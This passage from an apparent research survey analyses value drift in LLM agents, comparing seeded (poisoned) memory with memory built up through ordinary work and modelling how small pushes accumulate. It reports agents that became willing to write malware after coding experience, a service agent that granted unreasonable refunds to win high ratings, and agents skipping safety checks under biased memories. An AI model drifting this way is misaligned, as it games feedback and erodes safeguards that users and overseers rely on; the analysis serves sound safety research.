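As of October 2026, no one seems to have repeated both halves of this work on a frontier model. The three models tested were not frontier models even when the study appeared, and none used step-by-step reasoning, which Lu and colleagues switched off in Qwen. Outside teams can't compute the axis for a closed model, so only the developers of the most widely used systems could replicate the work on them.

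*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that capping thresholds set in English for Qwen 3 32B do not transfer to other languages. If the model's normal state in another language lies below the English threshold, capping alters its normal replies. If it lies far above the threshold, the model can drift a long way before capping has any effect. A company using the method would need to calibrate it for each language its users speak.

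*ContextEcho* tested newer models, from ten organisations, but it measured behaviour rather than internal position. Its results qualify the reassuring finding about coding, because some models drifted substantially in long coding sessions. One session ran to 9,643 steps, whereas Lu and colleagues' conversations ended after 15 turns. Neither the developer nor the level of reasoning was enough to predict how much a model drifted. Most of the changes were in models' tone and self-descriptions, so they may not involve values. Still, a company can't assume that technical work will keep an agent in character for months.

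*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) draws on 3,278 real conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Running these transcripts through an open model and projecting its activations onto the axis would show whether real messages move the model along it as the simulated ones did. The transcripts could not show how common such drift is, because they come only from people who reported harm.

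## Agents whose memory is seeded, and agents whose memory fills through work

The drift in those conversations was measured within a single session. Drift can last longer when agents have stored memory, and researchers have studied this both by seeding the memory and by letting agents fill it through work.

### From one task to the next

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, set out how experience turns into later behaviour. The agent retrieves part of its memory and carries out a task. It then gets feedback, such as a test result or a customer's rating. The system uses the feedback and the record of the task to propose changes to the memory, selects one of them (or none) and saves it. Reduced to memory alone, the loop is

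$$\tau_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g_t, M_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = U(M_t, \delta_t),$$

where $M_t$ is the memory before task $t$, $g_t$ is the goal of the task, $\tau_t$ is the record of what the agent did, and $\delta_t$ is the selected change. The agent's behaviour $\pi$ depends on the memory, and the update $U$ changes the memory for the next task.

Suppose the purchasing agent accepts a supplier without a safety certificate because its usual supplier is out of stock. The delivery arrives early, the warehouse manager thanks the agent, and the agent saves a note that uncertified suppliers can be faster. Before the next urgent order, it retrieves that note, accepts another uncertified supplier and, if all goes well, saves a second note. Nobody told the agent to care less about safety, but the feedback it received covered only speed.

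A change that led to success once is not necessarily safe to reuse elsewhere. Chen and colleagues suggest that an agent that keeps selecting such changes may drift without an attacker, but they do not measure this possible mechanism.

### Coding experience and requests for malware

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested memory that an agent had built up through work. They gave 50 real software problems to a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B. Over three rounds, the agent drew strategies from its earlier attempts. The researchers then placed these strategies and memories in its context window and sent it 160 requests for malicious code.

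Before the coding work, the agent refused 159 of 160 hostile requests (99.4%) and one succeeded (0.6%). Afterwards it refused 87 of the same requests (54.4%), 33 succeeded (20.6%), and the other 40 replies were neither refusals nor successful attacks. The requests were used only to measure the change, and the agent's memory came from ordinary programming, so this counts as natural drift.

The cause of the drop is less clear. The prompt that introduced the memory also told the agent it could use past strategies to help complete the current task, which may have made it more willing to complete any task. The baseline agent had no memory at all, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the experience's content from the effects of this instruction or the extra length. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules, refusals rose to 66.9% and successful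 attacks fell to 13.1%. The way the prompt presented the memory therefore seems to explain part of the effect.

### Refunds that earned high ratings

Shao and colleagues also studied agents that see which of their past actions earned good ratings. In one version, they wrote the past experiences themselves and gave the agent three successes and three failures to consult in each of 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one medical case, the agent followed its record of successes and offered a gunshot victim reassurance and a breathing exercise.

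Without memory, none of the models made an unsafe choice in these cases. With the written experiences, they made unsafe choices in 71.8% of cases on average. The agents had not accumulated these experiences themselves, although the paper discusses the results under memory accumulation. Under the definitions used here, the memory was seeded and the drift was induced. The results show that six well-chosen experiences can greatly change an agent's behavior, but not that an agent would ever collect those six.

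In another version, the agent built up its own memory. A customer-service agent based on Qwen2.5-72B started with an empty memory and dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds. Another model rated each reply, and the rating went into the agent's memory. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent with ten queries.

The agent's behaviour was stable through round 50 but had collapsed by round 60. The researchers found in the logs that, between those two checks, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with good ratings. A tester who stopped at round 50 would have reported a stable agent. Memory may be unusual in producing such a sudden change, since the same researchers found a gradual decline in models that trained themselves over 200 steps.

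The evidence for when the collapse happens comes from one run. With ten queries, each answer counts for 10 percentage points, and in a second run the lucky refund might come at round 20 or not at all.

It is also unclear how natural the feedback was. The paper's appendix includes a prompt that tells the rating model to give high scores only to a representative who lies about the product. That prompt is about selling a drone, so the refund run may have used a different one. If the refund run's instructions were similar, its drift was closer to induced than natural. But a real customer might also give top marks for an undeserved refund without being told to.

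### A memory that starts out contaminated

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts the agent with a memory that already contains misleading entries. It has 108 questions, three for each of 36 types of risk in areas such as healthcare, finance and privacy. In a further 83 cases, the agent carries out a workflow with tools such as email. Each case comes with a mixture of sound and misleading memories. The misleading ones are mostly accurate but leave out a warning or generalise too far. For example, a memory may record that a medicine relieved a headache but not who should avoid it.

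Each case has three rounds of related but different requests, and the system saves the agent's response in its memory after each round. In half of the runs, a model playing a biased user also gives feedback. It praises risky shortcuts and complains about safe answers that have a downside for the user. Another model judges whether each response is unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses from Qwen3-235B.

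| Cases | Feedback | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | None | 76.9 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| Questions | Biased | 76.9 | 86.1 | 83.1 |
| Workflows | None | 77.1 | 80.7 | 83.1 |
| Workflows | Biased | 74.7 | 85.5 | 90.4 |

On the questions without feedback, saving its own answers made almost no difference to the model's behavior. This doesn't show that accumulation is harmless, because the seeded memory had already misled the model in about three-quarters of the cases, and the model may handle the rest safely whatever is in its memory. One more flawed answer can't add much to a memory that already holds many misleading entries. The test can't measure the effect of saving a flawed answer to a clean memory, where it would be the only misleading entry.

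The other models' results show how a high starting point can hide an effect. In the third round of questions, feedback added 14 to 25 points to the unsafe rates of GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-3.7-Sonnet, which had the lowest rates in round 1, but only 2 to 9 points to those of the other six models. The rank correlation between a model's first-round rate and the later effect of feedback, calculated from the paper's figures, is −0.93. Much of this pattern probably comes from the scale, because models that start with high unsafe rates have less room to rise, so it is weak evidence that the agents least susceptible to seeding are the most susceptible to feedback. Measured as a share of the responses that were still safe, the effect of feedback is 38% to 56% for the first three models and 24% to 47% for the others, so the two ranges overlap.

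Later rounds also seem to contain harder cases. Xie and colleagues gave some of the models the same requests without memory, treating each round separately. Qwen3-Next-80B's unsafe rate on questions still rose from 42.6% in the first round to 64.8% in the third. Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate on workflows rose from 78.3% to 89.2%, the same rate it reached with memory. Qwen3-235B's workflow results without feedback may therefore have risen because the tasks got harder. Comparing runs with and without feedback in the same round avoids this problem.

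These controls support part of the paper's conclusions. On questions, the contaminated memory clearly made the models less safe, and biased feedback made them even less safe. In workflows, the models did about as badly without the memory, so there is little sign that it mattered. The paper reports no run of Qwen3-235B without memory, so it is unknown how much of the initial 76.9% the seeded entries caused.

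When the researchers switched the memory system to A-MEM, which organises memories more elaborately, Qwen3-32B's first-round rate fell from 77.1% to 60.2% on workflows but rose from 85.2% to 91.7% on questions. A susceptibility score measured with one memory system may therefore not hold for the same model with another.

### Personal habits applied to the wrong task

An agent can store a memory that its user is impatient or likes a bargain without anyone attacking it. The biased memories in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* recorded traits of this kind, which were unrelated to the agent's professional task. In one of the study's 105 scenarios, a user who skims novels asks the agent to merge a large product catalogue. The memory about novels can lead the agent to choose a quick validation of the data when the job needs a comprehensive one.

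The study compared an empty memory, a memory of neutral personal details and a memory that reflected one trait. Across eight models, the trait memories shifted 38% to 83% of the critical settings to worse values, while neutral memories shifted 5% to 12%. The effect persisted with three common memory systems that received the preferences through conversation and automatically selected what to keep. These systems often dropped the personal context, so a preference about holidays or reading became a general instruction.

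This test falls between seeding and accumulation. An ordinary user could supply all of these memories, but the researchers refined the scenarios over four attempts to cause as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. They therefore describe the result as measuring susceptibility, not how often drift occurs.

They also checked how much the effect depended on this tailoring by giving each scenario a set of memories written for a different one. The trait stayed the same, but the memories no longer shared vocabulary with the task. The excess over neutral memories fell from 0.742 to 0.632 for Gemini-3.1-Pro and from 0.430 to 0.177 for GPT-5.4, so the tailored test overstated the effect of untailored memories by a factor of 1.2 for the first model and 2.4 for the second. Gemini-3.1-Pro still had the larger excess, but no single conversion factor would have worked for both models. Estimating natural drift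 from the tailored result would be harder still, because even the untailored memories were written by researchers and did not come from real users.

Even a small share of trait memories among neutral ones could bring drift close to its maximum. If stored notes work the same way, the first few may affect drift far more than the next hundred, and a tester could not estimate the effect of a year's notes by multiplying the effect of one.

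### What seeding leaves out

A seeded entry skips the question of whether the agent would ever write it. Suppose the agent has a probability $w$ of writing a certain note and a probability $q$ of retrieving it in a later task, and that the note causes a drift $e$ when the agent retrieves it. If notes act independently, this note adds on average

$$w \times q \times e$$

to natural drift. A seeded test sets $w$ to 1. If the researchers put the note straight into the context window, they set $q$ to 1 too.

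Suppose a false note does 40 points of damage each time the purchasing agent retrieves it. In ordinary work, the agent has only a 1% chance of writing that note and would retrieve it for a quarter of its purchases, so the expected damage is 0.1 points per purchase. A mild note about saving money does 4 points of damage, but the agent is certain to write it and always retrieves it, so the expected damage is 4 points per purchase. The seeded test would rate the false note as ten times worse, although the mild note does 40 times as much damage in ordinary work.

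Researchers can measure the writing step separately. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) studied agents that read social content in the background while nobody is watching. It tested whether misleading content in an agent's short-term memory would enter long-term memory when a user asked the agent to save the session, and whether it then affected a new session. The researchers still chose the content, but it reached long-term memory only if the agent saved it. A tester could run ordinary work through the same two checks and estimate $w$ before addressing $e$.

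The formula still leaves out the most important part of accumulation, which is that the agent's notes are not independent. After the warehouse thanks it, the purchasing agent is more likely to use an uncertified supplier again, and so to write another note in favour of one. This feedback changes $w$ as the work goes on. The service agent's collapse after a single rewarded refund is an example, and a seeded test would have missed it unless the tester had thought of that refund.

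A defence against notes from outside can also make a seeded test misleading. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in memories that agents write for themselves, argues that contamination needs no adversary and that defences against adversaries don't limit it. If the purchasing agent had a filter that rejected any note the agent didn't write, the tester's notes would have no effect and the agent's susceptibility would be close to zero, but its own notes about uncertified suppliers would still get through. The study covers errors, not values, but the filter would miss both in notes the agent wrote itself.

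An entry may also weaken as memory accumulates. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents repeatedly rewrote a memory of at most 50 items over 200 stages. By the end, two smaller models did almost no better than they had without memory. The memory had stayed within its item limit, so the quality of the items must have declined. The experiment measured task success, but this much rewriting might also blur or delete a planted note. If so, a tester who measures drift immediately after seeding would overestimate how long the drift lasts.

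### Why accumulated memory is hard to test

Observing an agent for months is not enough to isolate the effect of its memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from one Enron mailbox, covering the 20 months before the energy company collapsed. Total safety violations rose over time both for this agent and for one without memory. The messages had become more numerous and more sensitive as the company got into trouble.

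To separate the two causes, the researchers saved copies of the agent's memory after different amounts of work. They tested each copy with the same requests and did not let the agent save anything from the test. They also gave these requests to an agent without memory. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent with memory behaved unsafely, the agent without memory did not, and the unsafe content could be traced to something retrieved. Across eight memory designs, these violations became more frequent as the memory grew. Changing the order of the earlier work made little difference, so the content of the memory seems to matter more than its order.

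No attacker was involved, but much of this behavior was probably not value drift. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' example of a medical office, an assistant answers one diabetic patient with another patient's details. Its priorities may not have changed, and it may only have more private information in memory to confuse. The behavior of their second kind of agent, which works with a developer's files and passwords, comes closer to value drift. The researchers think that routine notes about configurations made handling passwords look normal and drew the agent's attention away from safety instructions.

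Their score also counts only harm, so it would miss any violation that memory prevented but the other agent committed. To measure the net effect, a company would need to subtract those cases.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies used the same measure to test one agent with a seeded memory, with a memory filled through ordinary work, and with an empty memory. The table shows which conditions each experiment included.

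| Experiment | Seeded | From work | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, coding | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shao and colleagues, written experiences | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shao and colleagues, 100 rounds of service | No | Yes | At the start |
| Xie and colleagues | Yes | No | Some models |
| *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* | Yes | No | Yes |
| Al-Tawaha and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |

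*The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the full comparison. The study followed a group of agents that write company reports for 20 sessions, either with a false policy planted in their shared memory or with only their own saved reports added to it. With the planted policy, the safety score fell to 19.3% of its starting level within five sessions and stayed there. The paper's figures imply that the score did not fall when only the agents' own reports were added.

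The ceiling claim holds by a wide margin in this case. But the researchers had picked planted entries with a strong immediate effect, and the ordinary work repeated similar reports, which gave the agents little opportunity to drift. The paper describes the effect of the attack as 5.6 times the natural drift, but 5.6 is the ratio between the safety that remained in the two conditions. Natural drift in that direction was about zero, so it gives no basis for a size estimate or a ranking.

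As of October 2026, no one seems to have published the full experiment. Chen and colleagues surveyed 683 papers and found little work that checks a system again after it has resumed learning.

Most of the method already exists. The researchers would start with identical copies of an agent. One copy would keep an empty memory, one would work through a few hundred ordinary tasks and write its own notes, and one would receive seeded entries. A fourth should receive neutral entries of the same length as the seeded ones, because having any memories at all changes some decisions. At fixed intervals, the researchers would test each agent on the same requests, using a saved copy of its memory. They should also let the seeded agent keep working, to find out whether its work reinforces or weakens the planted entries.

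Some of the seeded entries should come from notes that other copies wrote during ordinary work, which would settle whether they are plausible.

Because one lucky refund can change an agent's course, each model would need several independent runs. Testing a strong ranking takes about 20 models, so ten runs of 200 tasks per model would total 40,000 ordinary tasks, roughly nine times as many as in the coding study with persuasive comments. A smaller first study could reuse the memories that Al-Tawaha and colleagues built up, plant entries in copies of the early, nearly empty ones, and give agents with these memories the same requests.

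## Small changes that add up over many steps

One objection to the claim that adversarial testing sets a ceiling on drift in ordinary use is that many weak pushes can add up to more drift than a tester's few strong ones. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that such drift may produce no detectable anomaly at any one step. Whether the objection holds depends on how much of each small change remains when the next one occurs.

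### Texts passed from model to model

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač et al., 2024) was among the first papers to test whether small biases in language models add up. Its models are long out of date, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still useful. One model received a text written by a person and passed its own version to a fresh copy of itself, which did the same, for 50 steps. In each chain, the model was told to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers ran five chains from each of 20 texts for every combination of six models and three instructions.

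At each step, the researchers measured the text's toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, difficulty and length. Difficulty barely changed after one pass but changed dramatically after many, so testing a single output would have missed the bias. Toxicity quickly fell to near zero.

To find where the chains were heading, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a property at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

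$$\text{end} = I + s \times \text{start}.$$

If one repeatedly feeds the result back into the formula, and $s$ is between −1 and 1, the value settles at $I/(1-s)$. Suppose that $I$ is 6 and $s$ is 0.4 for difficulty. A text that starts at 20 goes to 14, then 11.6, and eventually settles at 10, while one that starts at 5 goes to 8, then 9.2, and settles at the same value. The researchers call this end state an *attractor* and $1-s$ its strength. They found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property, and the attractors were stronger when the instruction gave more freedom.

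A single end state sometimes describes the results poorly. Texts from two Llama models ended up in two separate clusters of positivity, which a straight line can't represent.

In the chains where the instruction was to take inspiration from the text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step, but after nine steps Llama's was much less toxic. No attacker was involved, so this doesn't test the ranking claim directly, but it shows that a ranking based on one step can fail to hold after many, even when the kind of input stays the same.

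Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran longer chains with Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote ten texts that gave the same facts about artificial sweeteners, with certainty ranging from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale of 0 to 10. After 100 steps, all ten had converged to around 4.4.

Other properties changed at different speeds. A news story lost about two-thirds of its 26 tracked details, mostly in the first 20 steps. In a text about data privacy, the share of analytical terms such as "framework" and "pillars" kept rising throughout the chain. So when one measure levels off by step 20, others may still be changing. These studies concern texts, not agents' priorities, but a model may also rewrite an agent's file of notes many times.

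### Conversations that level off, and documents that don't

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift in conversations tends to settle at a limited level. At each turn, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far a model's next-token probabilities differed from those of GPT-4.1, their reference for staying on task. The divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical.

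In one experiment, models had to rewrite a passage as three bullet points in a formal style while the instructions asked for an increasingly casual style over eight turns. In the other, models played customers with a fixed goal in simulated shopping and airline conversations. The tested models were Qwen 2 7B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing in either experiment.

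The researchers also reminded the simulated customers of their goal at turns 4 and 7. The reminders reduced divergence by 6% to 12%, averaged over all turns. Another model rated how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and profile, and those ratings rose by 16% to 27%.

Dongre and colleagues explain the levelling off by a restoring force that pulls a model back when it has moved too far. They support this by fitting a line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next:

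$$\Delta D = a + bD.$$

A negative $b$ means that high divergence tends to fall. For the baseline runs, $b$ was between about −0.96 and −1.43. But a slope near −1 would also appear if each turn's divergence were an independent random draw around a fixed average, because a high draw is usually followed by a lower one. The result suggests that little carried over between turns, but it doesn't show that anything was pulling the model back.

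With reminders, the fitted slope for the smaller Llama model was −2.44. Taken literally, that slope implies that the model's swings around its equilibrium grow by 44% each turn, which contradicts the claim that drift stays bounded. Reminders also lowered the smaller model's estimated equilibrium from 20.4 to 17.6, but slightly raised the larger Llama's from 14.8 to 15.7. The fits use too few turns to estimate equilibria reliably, and eight turns are too few to rule out slow accumulation over a thousand.

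*ContextEcho* provides evidence from much longer runs, using a corpus of 57 real coding sessions. It found that drift in models' manner was already present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints and declined slightly afterwards. Similarly, longer texts in the political reading experiments had more effect only up to a point. However, in *ContextEcho*'s comparison of 23 models, each model read a session that a Claude model had produced. A model's own drift therefore couldn't influence the later steps, which removes one of the main ways drift might build up.

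Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models repeatedly edit a document and then reverse the edit. Each instruction ran in a separate session, so only the document carried errors forward. Three leading models lost an average of 25% of the content over 20 interactions. When the researchers extended the test to 100 interactions for four models, the loss slowed but did not level off.

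The losses measure damage to content, not value drift. About 80% of the loss came from occasional failures that each lowered the score by at least 10 points, so losses that accumulate over many steps need not come from many small changes. If value drift in agents works the same way, a tester should look for the rare but ordinary event that causes most of the drift, such as the undeserved refund that earned a high rating.

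Laban and colleagues stress that short tests don't always predict long ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two interactions but 48.3 and 64.1 after 20. Yet the rank correlation between the two sets of scores for all 19 models, calculated from the paper's figures, is 0.97. The short test predicted the models' ranking very well but was much worse at predicting how far their scores would fall. Both tests used ordinary edits, so this supports short tests of ordinary work, not short adversarial tests.

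### A simple model of accumulation

A short formula can show why some changes level off and others keep growing. Let $x(t)$ be an agent's drift at step $t$ and $u(t)$ the push it receives there. The *restoring tendency* $k$ is the share of existing drift that the agent loses at each step when nothing pushes it further. Then

$$x(t+1) = (1-k)\,x(t) + u(t).$$

If an agent has drifted by 0.20 and has a restoring tendency $k$ of 0.05, its drift shrinks to 0.19 before the next push is added. The agent keeps all of its earlier drift when $k$ is 0 and none of it when $k$ is 1.

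The figures here are illustrative and in arbitrary units, and no one has measured them in a real agent. A tester's single seeded push is 0.30. Ordinary pushes go in both directions, with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a mean of 0.001, which is 1/300 of the tester's push.

With $k = 0$, mean natural drift grows by 0.001 per step, reaching 0.30 at step 300 and 1.0 at step 1,000. The accumulation objection is correct in this case, and a company that treated 0.30 as the upper limit on drift would be wrong within a few hundred tasks.

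Some copies of the agent would pass that level much earlier. If the pushes are independent, the spread between copies (the standard deviation of their drift) is $0.01\sqrt{t}$. At step 100, the mean and the spread are both 0.10, so about 2% of copies have drifted beyond 0.30. Even if ordinary pushes averaged zero, the spread would reach 0.30 by step 900. The survey of security threats reports a simulation based on a similar random process, in which behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions. It calls this an order-of-magnitude estimate, because real inputs may vary more or less than the simulated ones.

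With $k = 0.05$, natural drift stops growing when the loss at each step equals the average push. This happens at

$$\bar{x} = \frac{0.001}{0.05} = 0.02.$$

The spread settles too. If $s^2$ is its square, each step keeps $(1-k)^2 s^2$ and adds $0.01^2$, so

$$s = \frac{0.01}{\sqrt{1-0.95^2}} \approx 0.03.$$

A drift of 0.30 is now almost nine standard deviations above the mean. Mean drift stays at 0.02 after 1,000 steps or a million, and the ceiling of 0.30 is safe in practice.

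The outcome therefore depends on $k$, the fraction of its drift that an agent loses per step, which a susceptibility score doesn't include. If ordinary pushes average $m$ and the seeded push is $S$, mean natural drift eventually exceeds $S$ whenever $k$ is below $m/S$. Here that limit is 1/300, or about 0.0033. An agent that loses 0.3% of its drift per step ends up with a mean drift of 0.33, which is above the tester's result.

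A short test could hardly distinguish this agent from one that loses nothing. Ten steps after the seeded push of 0.300, 0.291 would remain in this agent and the full 0.300 in the other. The difference is less than a third of the random variation that ordinary pushes cause over those ten steps.

### When pushes come in runs

The ordinary pushes considered so far have been independent, but an agent that works for one company will often get similar pushes in a row. The purchasing agent might handle urgent orders for a month, and almost all of them would favour speed over safety checks.

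Suppose that successive pushes correlate at 0.9. A push that is 0.010 above average is then followed, on average, by one that is 0.009 above average, then 0.0081, and so on. The mean drift is still 0.02, but the agent no longer gets as many opposing pushes to cancel the earlier ones. With $\rho$ for the correlation and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the pushes, the spread becomes

$$s = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1-(1-k)^2}}\sqrt{\frac{1+(1-k)\rho}{1-(1-k)\rho}}.$$

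The first part is the spread for independent pushes. The second part, about 3.6 here, raises the spread from about 0.03 to about 0.11. If the pushes follow a normal distribution, drift now exceeds 0.30 at an average of roughly seven steps in 1,000, though these steps would come in clusters and many runs would have none.

| Illustrative case | Mean drift | Spread | Share above 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
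| $k=0$, independent pushes, step 300 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 50% |
| $k=0$, independent pushes, step 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 99% |
| $k=0.05$, independent pushes, long run | 0.02 | 0.03 | Practically none |
| $k=0.05$, pushes correlated at 0.9, long run | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.7% |

In the last case, natural drift is on average one-fifteenth the size of the seeded push, but it occasionally exceeds it. A company that checked only the average would miss the steps where this happens. Whether they matter depends on what the agent is doing at the time.

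### An attacker who acts at every step

Someone who thinks adversarial susceptibility sets a ceiling on ordinary drift can reply that the comparison was unfair, because the tester acted once while ordinary use influenced the model a thousand times. The ceiling applies only when both act over the same number of steps, so the attacker must also be allowed to push at every step.

With a push of 0.30 at every step and $k = 0.05$, induced drift approaches

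$$\frac{0.30}{0.05} = 6.0.$$

This ceiling holds as long as no ordinary push exceeds 0.30. Suppose two copies start with no drift, and one is attacked while the other is in ordinary use. At every step both keep 95% of their drift, and the attacked copy then receives a push at least as large as the other's. The copy in ordinary use can therefore never drift further than the attacked copy, however correlated its pushes are.

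Given this reply, the ceiling claim still holds, but the ceiling is nearly useless because 6.0 is 300 times the natural mean of 0.02. That ratio is the seeded push divided by the average ordinary push. The restoring tendency doesn't change it, because it reduces both kinds of drift by the same proportion. If the company measures drift as a share of purchases, which can't exceed 1, a ceiling of 6.0 rules out nothing.

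A tester could get a tighter limit by using weaker pushes. In the example, ordinary pushes exceed 0.03 at only about 0.2% of steps. An attacker who pushes by 0.03 at every step reaches 0.03/0.05 = 0.60. Natural drift can exceed this only if the weighted average of recent pushes is above 0.03, which is extremely unlikely even with a correlation of 0.9. But the tester had to know the size of ordinary pushes to choose 0.03, and a purely adversarial test doesn't measure that.

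Researchers would also have to check that the effects of repeated attacks add up as the formula assumes. In tests by Saebo and colleagues, coding agents under adversarial pressure drifted more as they took more steps, but additional steps had a much less consistent effect than the pressure itself.

### When induced drift can predict natural drift

A tester can learn more from a seeded push by watching what happens afterwards. Suppose an agent's response is *linear*, meaning that a push half as large has half the effect and the effects of different pushes add up. Then the decay after one seeded push shows how much of any push remains after each later step.

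The tester would run two copies of the agent on the same ordinary work and seed only one of them. After $j$ steps, the weight of an old push is

$$w_j = \frac{x_{\text{seeded}}(j) - x_{\text{control}}(j)}{0.30}.$$

Natural drift at any step is the sum of all earlier pushes, each multiplied by the weight for its age. Its mean is the average ordinary push times the sum of the weights. With $k = 0.05$, the weights are 1, 0.95, 0.9025 and so on, which sum to 20. An average push of 0.001 then gives a mean drift of 0.02, the same as before. The method doesn't need a constant $k$, since the tester can add up the weights the experiment produces.

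This is the best case for the size claim, but it requires a longer test than a susceptibility score does. A tester who stopped after ten steps would capture only 40% of the total weight and predict a mean of 0.008 instead of 0.02. Capturing 95% of the weight takes about 60 steps. Early steps may still help predict later ones, since the end states that Perez and colleagues estimated from the first ten steps of their chains appeared to match the texts after 50 steps.

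The calculation also shows how the ranking claim can fail. Suppose a seeded push moves agent A by 0.30 and agent B by 0.20, while both receive ordinary pushes averaging 0.001. If A loses 5% of its drift per step and B loses 0.5%, their natural drift averages 0.02 and 0.20. B looked safer in the test but drifts ten times as much as A in use. If B's ordinary pushes were a third smaller, in line with its weaker response to the seeded push, its natural drift would still average about 0.13.

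The tester still needs to measure the ordinary pushes, which may be too small to detect one at a time. If an agent turns down an unsafe supplier 90% of the time, a test of 100 purchases has a standard error of 3 percentage points. An average push of 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points, is much smaller than that, so testing single inputs would take an enormous number of purchases. The tester could instead let the pushes build up over many tasks and measure the total, but that means observing ordinary use for a long time.

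In the formula, an agent left alone returns to its starting state. But it may instead return to the habits its developer trained into it, which comparing the two copies also can't show. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), three models played a sarcastic or a cold character for 100 turns. The cold character became warmer in all three models, and the sarcastic one generally became less hostile, especially in the DeepSeek and GPT models.

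Suppose a company gives its agent an unusual priority that is 0.4 away from the agent's trained default. With $k = 0.05$, the pull towards the default initially moves the agent by 0.02 per step, 20 times the average ordinary push. The agent ends up near 0.42. The pull acts on both copies, so it cancels when the tester subtracts one from the other. If a push fades quickly, the agent may therefore look stable while it is moving towards its default. Comparing the unseeded copy with its own starting state would reveal this drift.

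### Thresholds, feedback and rewritten notes

Real agents may not respond linearly. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of answers that fitted a particular character, such as a psychopathic one, and measured how often it then answered in character (*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, 2025). As they added examples, that rate rose slowly, then rapidly, then levelled off.

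They explain this by supposing that examples add up in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that a behaviour occurs to the probability that it doesn't. Suppose a behaviour starts at log-odds of −6, a probability of about 0.25%, and each push adds 1. The first push raises the probability to only 0.67%, but after six pushes the log-odds are 0 and the probability is 50%. A tester who assumed that every push adds the same 0.42 percentage points as the first would predict 2.8%.

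A tester could partly solve this problem by measuring log-odds instead of probabilities. Bigelow and colleagues' model predicted held-out results closely (average correlation 0.98), including the point at which behaviour would change suddenly. But they also found that each additional example had less effect than the one before. A single seeded push would not reveal this, so the tester would need pushes of several sizes. The examples in their study also all pointed in one direction within one context window, which is much simpler than a year of mixed work.

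Feedback is harder to handle because existing drift changes later pushes, as it did after the customer-service agent's rewarded refund. The model can represent this by adding $f\,x(t)$ to each push, where $f$ measures how strongly existing drift produces more. The effective restoring tendency is then $k - f$. With $k = 0.05$ and $f = 0.04$, it is 0.01, and mean natural drift rises from 0.02 to 0.10. With $f = 0.06$, drift grows 1% per step on its own, and the mean passes 0.30 at about step 140.

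This kind of feedback is still linear, so a seeded test can detect it if the seeded agent keeps working and produces its own later inputs. If the tester freezes the memory or supplies the same documents regardless of what the agent does, the test measures $k$ without $f$ and makes the agent look more stable than it is.

Feedback can also come from other agents. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) assigned agents a side on a disputed policy. Without input from others, every agent kept its side for 20 rounds, whichever of the five tested models it was based on. In discussions, agents based on GPT-4.1 stayed in opposing groups, while those based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did not. Testing each agent alone would have shown no difference by which to rank the models.

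How a model drifts may depend as much on its conversation partner as on the model itself. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate for 20 turns. Two copies of the same model tended to settle into a style typical of that model. In mixed pairs, Claude Haiku pulled its partners strongly towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily moved. Conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 have repeatedly ended in expressions of spiritual bliss, and Ko and Geiping mention one possible explanation, that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone. An agent's restoring tendency might therefore be high with one partner and close to zero with another.

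Notes that an agent writes for itself make the prediction fail for a different reason: their effect does not necessarily fade over time. A note stays in the file until someone deletes or rewrites it, and *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that repeated summaries can distort the preferences stored there. The telephone experiments suggest how this could happen, since hedged statements in Ghafouri and Ferrara's news story typically lost their hedges after a single step.

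Suppose the purchasing agent notes that uncertified suppliers "may sometimes be faster". After a few summaries, the note might read "are faster", which would give it more influence than when it was new. The same summaries might soften a tester's blunt claim that safety records are worthless. Weights based on how that planted claim decays would then be wrong for the agent's own cautious notes. To get the right weights, the tester would have to plant notes in the agent's usual wording and follow them through as many rewrites as they would undergo in use.

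## Estimating rare drift from samples of ordinary use

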